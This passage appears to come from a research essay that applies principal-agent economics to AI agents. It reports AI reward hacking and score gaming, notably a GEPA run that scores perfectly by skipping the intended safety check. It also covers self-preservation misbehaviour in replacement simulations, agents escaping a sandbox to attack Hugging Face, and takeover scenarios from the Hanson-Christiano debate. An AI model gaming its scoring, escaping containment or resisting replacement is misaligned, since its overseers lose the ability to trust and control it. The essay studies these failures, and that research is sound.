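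The agents hacked the score in 57 per cent of runs. The rate was 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 per cent for Kimi K2.5, though Kimi often recorded no experiments, and its rate was 47 per cent in runs where it did. Six of the seven agents showed signs of recognising the problem in most of their hacked runs. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60 to 54 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62 to 38 per cent, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose.

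These results agree with the theory that a measured score draws effort away from an unmeasured goal, but the theory leaves much unexplained. All the agents faced the same scoring, yet their hacking rates differed widely, and the same agent sometimes hacked and sometimes didn't on tasks of the same kind. The rate fell from 71 per cent with 100 rows of data to 48 per cent with 100,000, perhaps because more data made honest work easier. Similarly, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games and found that most of them cheated more as the games got harder. In terms of the multitask model, the effort required for honest work matters as well as the reward for cheating.

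Training also affects how often agents exploit flaws. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison on tasks with tools in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The comparison covers only one family of models. The survey also warns against combining rates from different benchmarks, because each rate depends on the benchmark's tasks and on how easily an agent can cheat. The 57 per cent from tasks with planted shortcuts is therefore not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

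None of these figures tests the prediction that hacking gets worse as agents gain tools. Wang and Huang propose testing it by giving the same model tool sets of different sizes and measuring the quality of its work on things the evaluation doesn't cover.

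## Whether agency theory counts against AI catastrophe

In 2019, the economist Robin Hanson considered whether delegating to AI agents would go badly if they became far more capable than the people they work for. He thought agency theory gave no reason to expect disaster, and that people who did expect it had ignored a large literature.

He was replying to *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of language models on human feedback. Christiano describes two ways in which people could lose control of the future. In one, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and investors grow richer on paper while losing effective control of what they own. In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems do well in training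 because good performance gains them influence, and they stay useful until people depend on AI so heavily that society couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. At that point the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate.

### Hanson's argument

The reply by Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, has four steps:

1. Christiano's scenario is an agency failure, in which AI agents take so much and serve people so badly that people end up far worse off.
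2. Economists typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are as smart as an agent can be, and still find only modest rents and losses.
3. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as noisy results and agents who coordinate with each other. Greater intelligence isn't one of them.
4. Anyone who expects smarter agents to cause far larger losses therefore has to explain why AI is different.

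Hanson does expect AI agents to collect more rent as they do more valuable work. He finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to everything else. If every amount in the website example were ten times larger, the designer's rent would rise from 10 to 100 and the owner's gain from 60 to 600.

Hanson also asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer advisers, and even less obvious that the cleverest possible advisers would be the worst. Hanson suspects that the child would do better with cleverer advisers.

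In 2020 the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed what agency theory could show about AI risk, and wrote that Hanson saw the literature as strong evidence against very high rents. Hanson corrected them, explaining that he had only said who had the burden of argument.

### Small rents and large influence

Christiano denies that his scenario needs unusually large rents. He told Carlier and Davidson that AI systems would collect ordinary rents, and that the main loss would come later, from how those systems used the influence they had gained. People might be richer overall but have lost most of their say over the future.

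Suppose people and AI systems divide each year's gains 60 to 10, as the owner and designer do. People save a tenth of their share, and the AI systems save all of theirs. The AI systems then own 10/16 of all new savings, although they receive only a seventh of the gains.

The calculation assumes that an AI system can keep what it earns. Hanson and Christiano agree that an AI's owner would collect its ordinary wages, as slave owners did, so only rents could make the AI itself rich. These rents need not be money, since an AI might use spare computing power for its own purposes. But a system that its owner switches off after each task would find it hard to save anything.

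The clarification did not persuade Hanson. He replied that the worry that AIs might become richer than people is an old one, whereas Christiano's essay was about machines that seem to help people while manipulating them, which is an agency problem. Carlier and Davidson thought this was a reasonable reading of the essay. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on their review, offered as evidence against that version of the story that people have pursued more proxies, and pursued them harder, since the industrial revolution, and life has mostly got better.

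On Christiano's own account of what he means, agency theory can help estimate how much influence AI systems will gain, but not what they will do with it. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who spends his earnings on a gun and shoots the principal, a harm that would not count as agency rent.

The software engineer Wei Dai raised a more basic question about Carlier and Davidson's review, asking why imperfect monitoring should produce any rent. Competition between agents should bid the rent down to zero, and in one textbook model the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that leaves the agent no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed their statement that agents "will" get some rents to say that they "could".

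Wei Dai's reasoning leaves out limited liability, which here means that the designers can't pay the owner. Suppose a hundred identical designers want the website job and one offers to do it for a bonus of 20 instead of 25. He would expect 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 from working hard and 0.4 × 20 = 8 from idling. The owner can see that he would idle, so she turns him down, and the rent remains however many designers compete. If the designers had savings, they could bid for the job until its price reached 10, which would eliminate the rent. Wei Dai's reasoning is therefore right for agents who can pay in advance. An AI system that owns nothing can't, which is a reason to expect rents, provided that it wants something its principal can give or withhold.

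The size of those rents is an open question. Carlier and Davidson expect them to rise if AI work becomes harder to monitor, and to fall if cheap copying increases competition among AI systems.

### A principal who is less capable than the agent

Christiano pointed out that economists who assume a perfectly rational agent usually assume a perfectly rational principal too. The models Hanson relies on therefore contain no gap in intelligence between the two. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reply to Hanson, and a commenter on it added that intelligence isn't a variable in these models at all. "The literature has not found that smarter agents are more problematic" could therefore be true because nobody has looked.

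Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, noticed that the usual assumption also limits how badly things can go. A rational principal who knows what she is dealing with never expects to lose by delegating, because if she did, she would not delegate. In the website example, the owner can always pay nothing and get 40, so she gets at least 40 in any version of the model that keeps this option, however clever the designer is.

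Hanson replied that economists do have models with boundedly rational principals and perfectly rational agents, and that these models don't show huge extra rents. When a commenter asked which models he meant, he first linked to a search for "principal agent" and later gave three papers, but the commenter found that none of them combined a limited principal with a fully rational agent. Carlier and Davidson, who consulted several contract theorists, found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Most economists who study limited rationality are interested in firms that exploit their customers or workers, so they model the agent as the less rational party.

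Few models so far have a principal who is less intelligent than the agent. In *Friend or Foe* and in Garber's off-switch games, the human is less informed than the AI, which is not quite the same as being less intelligent. In Yılmaz and colleagues' model, it is the agent who has a false picture of the world.

Christiano thinks most researchers would treat a gap in intelligence as equivalent to a gap in information. Someone who can't work out an answer is in much the same position as someone who hasn't been told it, so both gaps should cause the same losses. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause problems, chiefly information about the agent's ability and effort, and that smarter agents don't necessarily have more of it.

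AI agents may well have more private information about their effort if the principal can't follow the work. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, and will need AI systems to review other AI systems. A reviewer who can't tell careful work from a plausible imitation lacks the information about effort that Hanson has in mind. In the website example, the rent needed to induce high effort tripled when idle work succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 40.

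But even that didn't ruin the owner, who could settle for low effort. Hidden information makes delegation less profitable, but delegation becomes catastrophic only if something else also goes wrong, such as the principal losing the option to refuse.

Christiano argues that a child monarch is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because she then has to defer more and more to advisers too. Suppose each kingdom is worth 10 to its ruler when both govern alone. If only one ruler hires brilliant advisers, that ruler gets 12 and the neighbour gets 4. If both hire, neither gains an advantage, and each keeps 7 after the advisers take their share. Each ruler does better by hiring whatever the other does, so both hire and end up with 7 instead of 10.

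Hanson had asked for a concrete model in which competitors lose when the pool of advisers gets smarter, and this is one. It doesn't prove much, since the numbers are invented. If the advisers also doubled what each kingdom produced and took the same share, both rulers would end up with 14. Still, the example shows that perfectly rational principals can all lose from delegation while the agents collect only moderate rents. Carlier and Davidson mention a similar case, in which competitors accept a risky AI because each gains from it while everyone else bears part of the danger. They would look for theorems about it in public economics, which routinely studies such side effects.

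The option to refuse to delegate can also disappear gradually. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have nobody else to turn to, and the employees could stop any attempt to dismiss them. A theorem that compares delegating with not delegating would no longer describe the choice people faced.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

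Carlier and Davidson's main objection is that in almost every principal-agent model, the principal knows all the actions open to the agent, while many stories of AI disaster are about an action that nobody foresaw. In one of Stuart Russell's examples, people ask an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it invents a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

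A model that assumes the principal knows every action the agent could take can't show that unforeseen actions are rare or harmless. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, agreed that rents in agency models are typically modest. But he thought the only thing we can infer about unforeseen catastrophic actions is that economists haven't been very interested in them.

The website example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the designer can fill the site with stolen photographs. This takes no effort and guarantees that the site succeeds, but it leads to a lawsuit that costs the owner 1,000. With a bonus of 25, the designer gains 25 by using the photographs and only 10 by working hard. An owner who knew about the photographs would not offer the bonus and would still get 40. An owner who didn't know would offer it, expecting to get 60, and end up with 100 −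 25 − 1,000 = −925. The designer's rent is only 25, so it is a poor measure of the harm to the owner.

Carlier and Davidson doubt that adding unawareness to the models would help much, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the lawsuit cost 50 instead of 1,000, the owner would end up with 25, and economics provides no basis for choosing the right figure for AI. In one existing model, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can raise short-run results at the expense of later ones. The worker does so and the employer suffers, which is obvious without the model. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks that simple terms in a system's objective could easily prevent harmful actions, but he couldn't use an agency model to check whether he had included all the terms he needed.

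They also complain that the models are brittle, meaning small changes in the assumptions can change the answer. Two examples are the penalty that is almost never imposed and the contract that stops working when the buyer and seller have slight doubts. A finding about one kind of delegation may therefore be of little use for understanding another.

In reply to these objections, Hanson says thousands of critics have complained that economic theory rests on unproven assumptions and that its conclusions are sensitive to them. He argues that the same complaint would count against any theory in any field. He also thinks it is unreasonable to dismiss a literature for not trying every combination of assumptions, since no literature has done so.

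He also points out that economists built these models to explain real agency relations, which are full of things the principal never thought of. If this unawareness caused much of the trouble in real firms, models that leave it out would fit badly, and economists would have an obvious gap to fill. Critics must then believe either that unawareness differs in kind or scale when the agent is an AI, or that a model of it would be a real contribution, in which case they should write one. It also doesn't matter if the conclusions follow quickly from the assumptions, since the same is true of supply and demand, which is a useful model.

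The point about real relations is the strongest of these. Employers and investors have always hired people who could do things they hadn't imagined, and most were not ruined by it. Carlier and Davidson accept that the AI scenarios require unawareness on a very different scale, and that this departure from past experience counts against the scenarios. They add that the departure follows fairly naturally if a huge gap in intelligence opens suddenly.

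Hanson also seems right that we can learn something from models of unawareness. Carroll's principal, who knows that there are actions she hasn't thought of, can guarantee herself a profit only if the possible losses have a limit. That result isn't obvious, and it gives developers a reason to check whether their own possible losses are limited. But it doesn't support Hanson's optimism, because the losses from catastrophic risks have no useful limit.

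The general complaint about unrealistic assumptions deserves less weight than he gives it here. Carlier and Davidson object to a particular assumption that excludes the event in dispute, not to simplification in general. Similarly, a model of house prices that assumes no earthquakes may be excellent, but it provides no evidence about earthquakes.

Much then depends on whether people would notice trouble in time. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, thinks it quite unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor their profitable AIs would miss a radical change in them. But Christiano argues in his essay that attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems work only while the people or programs checking them understand more than the systems do, and that such systems will try to pass whatever test is used. He also worries that people who deal well with small failures may never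 see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

### Whether anyone can enforce the contract

*And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (Armstrong, 2019) gives examples of child monarchs betrayed by their agents. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya at the age of ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong thinks Hanson finds modest losses because Hanson looks at economics, where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, rather than politics, where agents have often got away with them.

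The list of overthrown child rulers is selective, as a commenter objected. Advisers depose adult rulers too, and only a higher rate among children would suggest that less capable principals are in more danger. Armstrong answered that he had mentioned child rulers mainly because Hanson had, and that he meant their overthrow as an example of an agency problem that economists seldom, if ever, list. The cases do establish that narrower point, since models with enforceable contracts leave out overthrow, one of the worst things an agent can do. Hanson replied to such criticism that plenty of the literature doesn't assume enforceable contracts and takes social norms seriously.

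Another commenter thought Armstrong had misunderstood what the contract was. In the commenter's view, people delegate to an AI by giving it motives through training or code, not by signing a legal agreement with it, so those motives are the "contract". No court has to enforce this contract, the commenter argued, because the AI acts on its motives and has reason to protect them from change. Carlier and Davidson replied that in a principal-agent model an agent's motives belong in its utility function, and that the contract is separate and has to be enforced by somebody.

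"Contract" can workably mean either a legal agreement or the AI's motives, but each meaning raises a different problem. A legal agreement requires someone who can punish an AI for breaking it. With motives, enforcement is automatic, but everything depends on whether training produced the motives the developers intended. If it didn't, an AI that faithfully protects its motives is worse for its principal than an employee who can be sued.

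Carlier and Davidson think enforcing legal agreements with AI systems is plausible while the systems are about as smart as people, or if people can use powerful AI systems as enforcers. They also report Garfinkel's suggestion that people would stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to agreements. This assumes people would find out early enough and still be able to stop.

Some contracts hold without a court because both sides want to keep trading. Suppose an AI gains 5 a year from trading with people and values each year's gains at 95 per cent of the previous year's. The relationship is worth 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100 to it. It will keep its promises if breaking them would gain it 80, but not if it could seize 150. Carlier and Davidson doubt that the prospect of future trade would restrain an AI too powerful for the police and army to restrain. Such an AI could copy itself to do the work or trade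 with other AIs, so it might gain almost nothing from dealing with people.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law people and AI systems are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other first, although both would suffer from the conflict. To avoid this, they propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can, so that the two sides could build up a long series of small, profitable deals. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib explains that he means very capable systems that act independently. Keeping deals small reduces what such a system can gain by cheating on any one of them, but not what it could gain by seizing everything at once, so the proposal still depends on the AI valuing the trade.

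In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems might leave human wealth alone even if they could easily take it. If a coalition of AIs robbed people, each member would have to wonder whether it was next, and confidence in all property would suffer. He compares this with the other 49 states leaving alone Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of non-federal wealth. The argument works only if AIs would see an attack on people as a precedent for attacks on each other. They might instead distinguish people from machines and trust other AIs to keep to that distinction.

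Under these proposals, AI systems with property rights could keep their wages as well as their rents. While people own AI systems, the owners collect the wages and the systems can keep only their rents. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi explains that people would no longer own the AIs, though they could own land, other companies and the firms that supply AI with data and computing power. Keeping both wages and rents might give AI systems a stake in the law, but it would also speed up the shift in influence that Christiano described in 2019.

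### Christiano and Hanson since then

Christiano has become much more worried. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the actual risk to be lower because they won't go that fast. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three.

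Christiano presents such numbers as subjective opinion and says there is no reference class from which to calculate them. Hanson in effect argued in 2019 that all other cases in which people have delegated to agents form such a class. Christiano now describes a principal far weaker than any in that class. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance that within a year AI systems will be much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of controlling them.

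Hanson's more recent writing relies less on agency theory. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compares fears about AI with fears about immigrants or about a younger generation that questions tradition, and concludes that fears about AI have more to do with change in general than with AI. A critic in *Why not wait on AI risk* complains that Hanson gives his own argument for safety without saying which of Christiano's premises is wrong.

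One part of his 2019 essay has aged badly. He argued that even if AI agency problems were unusually severe, it was too early to work on them, since nobody knew what powerful AI would be like. He compared such work to worrying about cars in the year 1000, and in a later conversation he put human-level AI at least a century away. Developers now have agents to study and failures to learn from. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment meant to isolate them and attacked systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is little evidence of the size of agency rents, but the agents clearly did something their principal had tried to prevent.

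## Whether language-model agents behave as the models predict

Principal-agent theorems assume that an agent compares payoffs and picks the highest. With people, money can usually stand in for the payoff. A language model has no use for money, so researchers write a payoff into its instructions and test whether it chooses the option with the highest payoff.

In an early experiment without payment, Phelps and Ranson (2023, *Of Models and Tin Men*) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two principals, a customer and a company. In one set-up, the prompt described a shopping assistant devoted to Shell Oil's profits. The assistant had to choose between a Tesla and a Porsche Cayenne for a customer who wanted an electric car. Over 960 trials, which also included a set-up about renting films, the researchers varied whether the customer, the company, both or neither would read the assistant's explanation.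 Both models overrode a principal's wishes. GPT-3.5 responded more to who would read the explanation, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the values from its training.

Phelps and Ranson pointed out that a model reaches its users already trained, so users whose values differ from the trainers' can't simply retrain it. They suggested external incentives instead, like a salesperson's bonus, but these can work only if models respond to them.

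### Hidden effort and shared credit

An AI agent's effort is often hard to observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* considers a supervising AI that assigns subtasks to other agents. These subordinates read material that the supervisor never sees, and they may reveal only part of their reasoning.

Shared credit makes hidden effort harder to motivate. Suppose two designers build the website together, and each one's effort costs him 10 and adds 15 to the website's value, so both should work. If they split the value equally, though, each gains only 7.5 from his own effort, so neither works. Each would need two-thirds of the value to make working worthwhile, and they can't both have that much. Holmström proved in 1982 that when effort is hidden and the members of a team divide exactly what they produce, usually no division gets everyone to work efficiently.

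An outsider can solve the problem by keeping some of the value when the team falls short. For example, an owner could pay each designer 11 if the site is worth 30 and nothing otherwise. Each then works if he expects the other to.

### Paying to protect another agent

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns the team problem into a text game for two or more AI agents. Each agent has a list of options with visible values, such as 13, 8, 6 and 2. One option is secretly unsafe, and the agent should choose the most valuable safe one. Only another agent can find out which option is unsafe, by paying a fee and giving up the 0.35 it could have earned by answering an easy question of its own. It can then post a warning.

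In the main experiment a script played the partner, so that the pair succeeded if and only if the model paid. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share. Paying therefore raised the model's own payoff only if

share > 0.35 + fee.

With a fee of 0.10, the threshold is 0.45. Below it, paying still benefits the pair, since it costs at most 0.75 and produces 1.

Malenfant tested five models, each on 3,015 decisions across nine fees. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model paid. "Just below" and "just above" mean that paying would change the model's own payoff by 0.05.

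| Model | Just below the line | On the line | Just above | All cases below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 68.9 | 100 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 14.8 | 100 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Malenfant estimated each model's line as the share at which it would pay half the time. The estimates differed from the predicted line by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. The difference between Sol and Nemotron comes almost entirely from their choices exactly on the line, where both options earn the same and the theory doesn't predict which one a model will choose.

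Fable paid nearly every time, although it gave the right answer to all 1,005 questions about which choice would earn it more. Its typical explanation just below the line acknowledged that not paying would earn it 0.05 more, and then declined to put the other agent at risk for so little. (The prompt asked for a short explanation that included a check on safety or format, which may have encouraged such reasoning. But all five models got the same request, so it can't explain why they differed.)

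Opus also understood the payoffs perfectly. Its error is small even though it paid in 46.3 per cent of the cases below the line, because the error depends only on its choices close to the line. There, the share of cases in which it paid rose from 14.8 to 100 per cent, so the halfway point falls just below the predicted line. Further down, where paying would cost it more, it paid about 59 per cent of the time, and when its share was zero, about 67 per cent.

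Opus accepted large losses to protect its partner's safety but refused small ones, which is odd for an agent that cares about others. If it put a fixed value on its partner's safety, it would do the reverse. According to Malenfant, its explanations near the line mostly followed the stated payoff, while appeals to safety became common where the conflict was larger, but nobody has shown what causes this pattern.

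When the fee is 0.10, a principal who relied on the theorem would promise Fable a share of more than 0.45, but Fable paid about 95 per cent of the time even with no share.

### When the partner also has a choice

Malenfant also had the models play the whole game with each other, using equal shares. At a fee of 0.10, each agent's payoff depends on both choices as follows.

| | Partner pays | Partner doesn't pay |
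|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent doesn't pay | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If both agents pay, or if neither does, neither gains by changing its choice alone. An agent that counts only its own payoff should pay only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its partner will. Once the fee exceeds 0.15, such an agent should never pay, although the two would still be better off if both paid, until the fee reaches 0.30.

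The models' behaviour looks quite different in this version. With a scripted partner, Fable had been the most generous model and Sol had never paid against its own interest. Here, Fable paid only 27 per cent of the time at a fee of 0.10 and about 6 per cent at 0.15. Sol paid 80 per cent of the time at a fee of 0.25, where paying could only lower its own payoff, and 4 per cent at 0.40.

Fable may have doubted that its partner would pay, in which case paying would have protected the partner but not made the pair succeed. Sol's behaviour is close to what would maximise the pair's combined score, so that may have been its goal here, while its goal in the scripted game may have been its own payoff. Whatever the reasons, someone who had seen only the scripted results would have predicted both models' behaviour incorrectly.

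Cooperation is harder in larger teams, because the team succeeds only if everyone chooses correctly. With ten agents and a fee of 0.10, an agent should pay only if it is about 98.8 per cent sure that each of the other nine will choose correctly. Opus paid 90 per cent of the time in pairs but only 15 per cent in teams of ten. Sol still paid 96 per cent of the time, but its teams of ten succeeded only 69 per cent of the time.

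### Perfect success without the intended behaviour

Malenfant next used GEPA, a method in which a model reads the records and scores of its own games and rewrites its instructions to score higher. Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which Muse paid to uncover the danger fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent.

Muse had found that the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so it chose the second-highest and didn't need a warning. The incentive constraint predicts this result. An agent that pays the fee and chooses correctly scores 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 when its partner does the same. If both skip the fee, answer their easy questions and guess the danger correctly, each scores 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1. As with the reward hacking described earlier, the scoring rewarded behaviour the designer hadn't intended.

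When Malenfant made the position of the unsafe option unrelated to its value, Muse's success rate with the new instructions fell to 12.5 per cent. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, the rate fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89 per cent of the time in the first of those versions and 100 per cent in the second. For Opus, GEPA produced three sets of instructions, and Opus succeeded every time in the original game with each of them. With one set, Opus always paid, and it kept succeeding when the pattern changed. With the other two, it hardly ever paid, and when the pattern changed it failed just as Muse did.

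Malenfant's remedy, a training method called CREDIT, presents the same visible options several times with a different one unsafe each time, so that no rule based on visible values can always work. It rewards paying for information only when the information improves the result by more than it costs. CREDIT restored the intended behaviour in Muse and Opus, which then paid and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. But it didn't teach them when the information was worth buying, and they also paid when they didn't need to. In the version where the least valuable option is unsafe, the obvious choice is already the right one, and Opus's payments never improved the result.

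### Algorithms built to maximise a payoff

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) note that an AI agent paid by the token can gain by thinking longer than it needs to or by secretly using a cheaper model. They study a contract that instead pays the agent a share, a, of the value of its results. The agent chooses which language model to use and how many tokens, x, to spend.

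Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the model's capability, meaning the accuracy it approaches with unlimited tokens, and k is its saturation rate, which measures how fast it gets there. If each token costs c, the agent spends tokens until the next one would bring it no more than it costs:

a · M · k · e^(−kx) = c.

Accuracy is then M − c/(ak). The principal keeps the fraction 1 − a of the value, so she gets

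(1 − a)(M − c/(ak)) = M + c/k − aM − c/(ak).

A larger share costs her more but buys more tokens. Her gain is greatest when c/(a²k) = M, so the best share is

a = √(c / (Mk)).

This has the same form as Carroll's share, √(c/y), because both principals maximise a product of the same shape. Unlike Carroll's principal, this one knows the whole accuracy curve.

The formula applies when the agent has only one model to choose from. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to a small Llama model on mathematics problems and found M = 82 and k = 0.00473. At a cost of 0.02 per token, the best share is about 23 per cent. If the agent can also use an even smaller model that costs a quarter as much per token, it switches to the larger one only when its share reaches about 37 per cent. On the fitted figures, the principal should offer that much, because she then keeps about 45 points of accuracy, compared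 with about 37 under the best contract for the smaller model.

To test the theory, Sreenivas and Larson let a learning algorithm choose the model and the number of tokens. It tried different combinations and, based on the payoff from each round, gradually chose those with the highest payoffs more often. After 2,000 rounds, it switched models at shares typically within 10 to 15 per cent of the predictions. A second algorithm, in the role of the principal, also settled on a contract close to the predicted one.

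This is good evidence that the derivation is right and that the fitted curves describe the models well, but little evidence that language models respond to contracts, because the algorithm only searches for a higher payoff. Sreenivas and Larson also had three large language models make the same choices, telling them to maximise profit and giving them a record of the last 20 rounds. All three chose the better model more often as the share rose, but used fewer tokens than would have maximised their profit. Two of them also chose the expensive model too often at low shares.

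### Does a promised bonus do anything?

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes measuring whether an agent responds to an incentive before relying on that incentive. The proposal starts from the principle that a payoff-maximising agent will not change its behaviour if a promised reward changes neither what it can do nor what it receives. The text of such a promise can still influence a language model in other ways.

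In an experiment with 60 office tasks, some prompts included a message that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The agents succeeded 90 per cent of the time without the message and 87 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). The test was weak, however, because the agents always succeeded in three of the four kinds of task, so any effect could show only in the 15 scheduling tasks. Su also acknowledges that the bonus was never real, since nobody can pay a language model.

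Giving agents a stronger model for valuable tasks, more thinking time and a second attempt raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60 to 100 per cent. Su treats these resources as part of the incentive, but they would help even an agent that was indifferent to rewards. Su's main measure, incentive elasticity, has the same problem. It is the percentage change in the principal's return divided by the percentage change in the resource or reward, so it can be large even if the agent hasn't responded to an incentive. Su estimated these elasticities in a simulator with a built-in rule for how agents respond, so the estimates aren't evidence of how language models respond to incentives either.

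Malenfant's payoffs were also only text, yet a slight change in them moved Sol from never paying to always paying. This is compatible with Su's result, because Malenfant's payoffs showed the model which of two easy actions would earn it more, while Su's bonus rewarded the model for succeeding at something it was presumably already trying to do. A stated payoff may therefore work more like an instruction about what to aim for than like pay.

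*The AI Agent's Dilemma* by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) had language models play both principal and agent. As Malenfant summarises it, the models playing principal preferred enforceable incentive contracts to ones that relied on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the theoretical prediction. Human principals in a similar experiment came to prefer bonuses they were not obliged to pay. The language models thus followed the theory more closely than people did, possibly because they were reasoning about what economics textbooks recommend. Their training data surely includes a great deal of economics.

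### Behaviour that pay does not explain

In Su's theoretical model, an agent who earns a bonus for every success he claims, with nobody checking, always claims success. The language models given office tasks didn't do this. Working without the extra resources, they claimed 54 successes in 60 tasks and achieved 54. With the message about a bonus, they claimed 53 and achieved 52. They had no real bonus to gain by lying, though, and Su expects false claims to matter more in longer jobs where the agent controls its own reporting.

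Behaviour that looks like a response to pay can have another cause. When Muse played Malenfant's unscripted game, it uncovered the danger 77 per cent of the time when doing so was free, and 3 per cent of the time when the fee was 0.40. This drop is consistent with the theory, but an agent that stops paying out of self-interest should answer the easy question and collect 0.35, and Muse never collected it. As the fee rose, the share of Muse's answers that followed the game's format fell from 72 to 3 per cent, and the scoring counted an unreadable choice as a decision not to pay. A principal who saw only how often Muse paid could therefore mistake formatting errors for shirking.

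Language models have also acted against their principals without being offered a reward. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites simulations in which models from the leading developers learned that they were about to be replaced, and then misbehaved. It argues that language models can acquire goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. Such a goal could take the place of money in a principal-agent model, but a principal who doesn't know about it can't work out which contract would offset it. The simulations were designed to create this conflict, so they are evidence that such behaviour can occur but don't measure how often it does in ordinary work.

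### What counts as a trained model's payoff

The payoff stated in the prompt is one candidate for the agent's payoff in the theorems. Sol and Nemotron followed it closely when their partner was a script, but Fable mostly ignored it, so we can't simply assume that it is the agent's payoff.

The reward that a model gets in training is another. The training program uses this reward to decide which behaviour to strengthen. Despite the name, the model doesn't collect or spend it, and it stops when training ends. The incentive constraint still applies to the training process, which will tend to strengthen whichever behaviour scores highest among those it tries. GEPA illustrates this, although it changes instructions rather than the model itself. It found a way to score 1 where the intended behaviour scored 0.55.

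A developer can't infer a finished model's dispositions from the training reward. Malenfant used the same score to produce all three of Opus's sets of instructions, but Opus always paid under one set and hardly ever paid under the other two. If training that changes the model itself is just as unpredictable, the model's dispositions are hidden information in the economists' sense, except that the model may be unable to report them.

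A third answer comes from economists, who usually don't ask what goes on inside an agent. If its choices are consistent enough, they can work out a payoff that it acts as if it were maximising, and use that to predict what it will do under a new contract. This works very well for Sol and Nemotron with a scripted partner, but not for Opus. A principal who tested Opus only close to the line would conclude that it rarely pays when paying is against its interest. She would then expect it to pay even less often with no share at all, and would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

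## When impossibility theorems carry over to real AI systems

A theorem about what an agent will choose fails if the agent chooses something else, as Opus did. Impossibility theorems assume less about the agent. They show that even a very capable agent in good conditions cannot achieve a particular goal, so they might hold for AI systems whose choices nobody can predict.

### The direction of an idealisation

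The off-switch theorem's guarantee assumes a human who always answers correctly. Real people make mistakes, so the guarantee may fail when it is needed. But a proof that something is impossible even for a flawless human with a perfect connection to the AI also applies to real people, who make mistakes and have worse connections.

An impossibility result for an idealised model doesn't always carry over to real systems. If nothing an owner measures depends on security checks, no bonus will get a selfish web designer to do them. This holds even if the owner knows all the designer's costs, so it also holds if she has to guess them. But it fails if she can hire an inspector, which the model doesn't allow for, or if the designer has a conscience and does the checks unpaid. Assuming a perfectly rational, selfish designer is an idealisation, but the selfishness makes the owner's problem harder than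 it would be with a more conscientious designer.

Anyone applying an impossibility theorem to a real system has to check whether each assumption makes the task easier or harder than it really is. The result still holds without the assumptions that make the task easier, but dropping any of the others may make the task possible.

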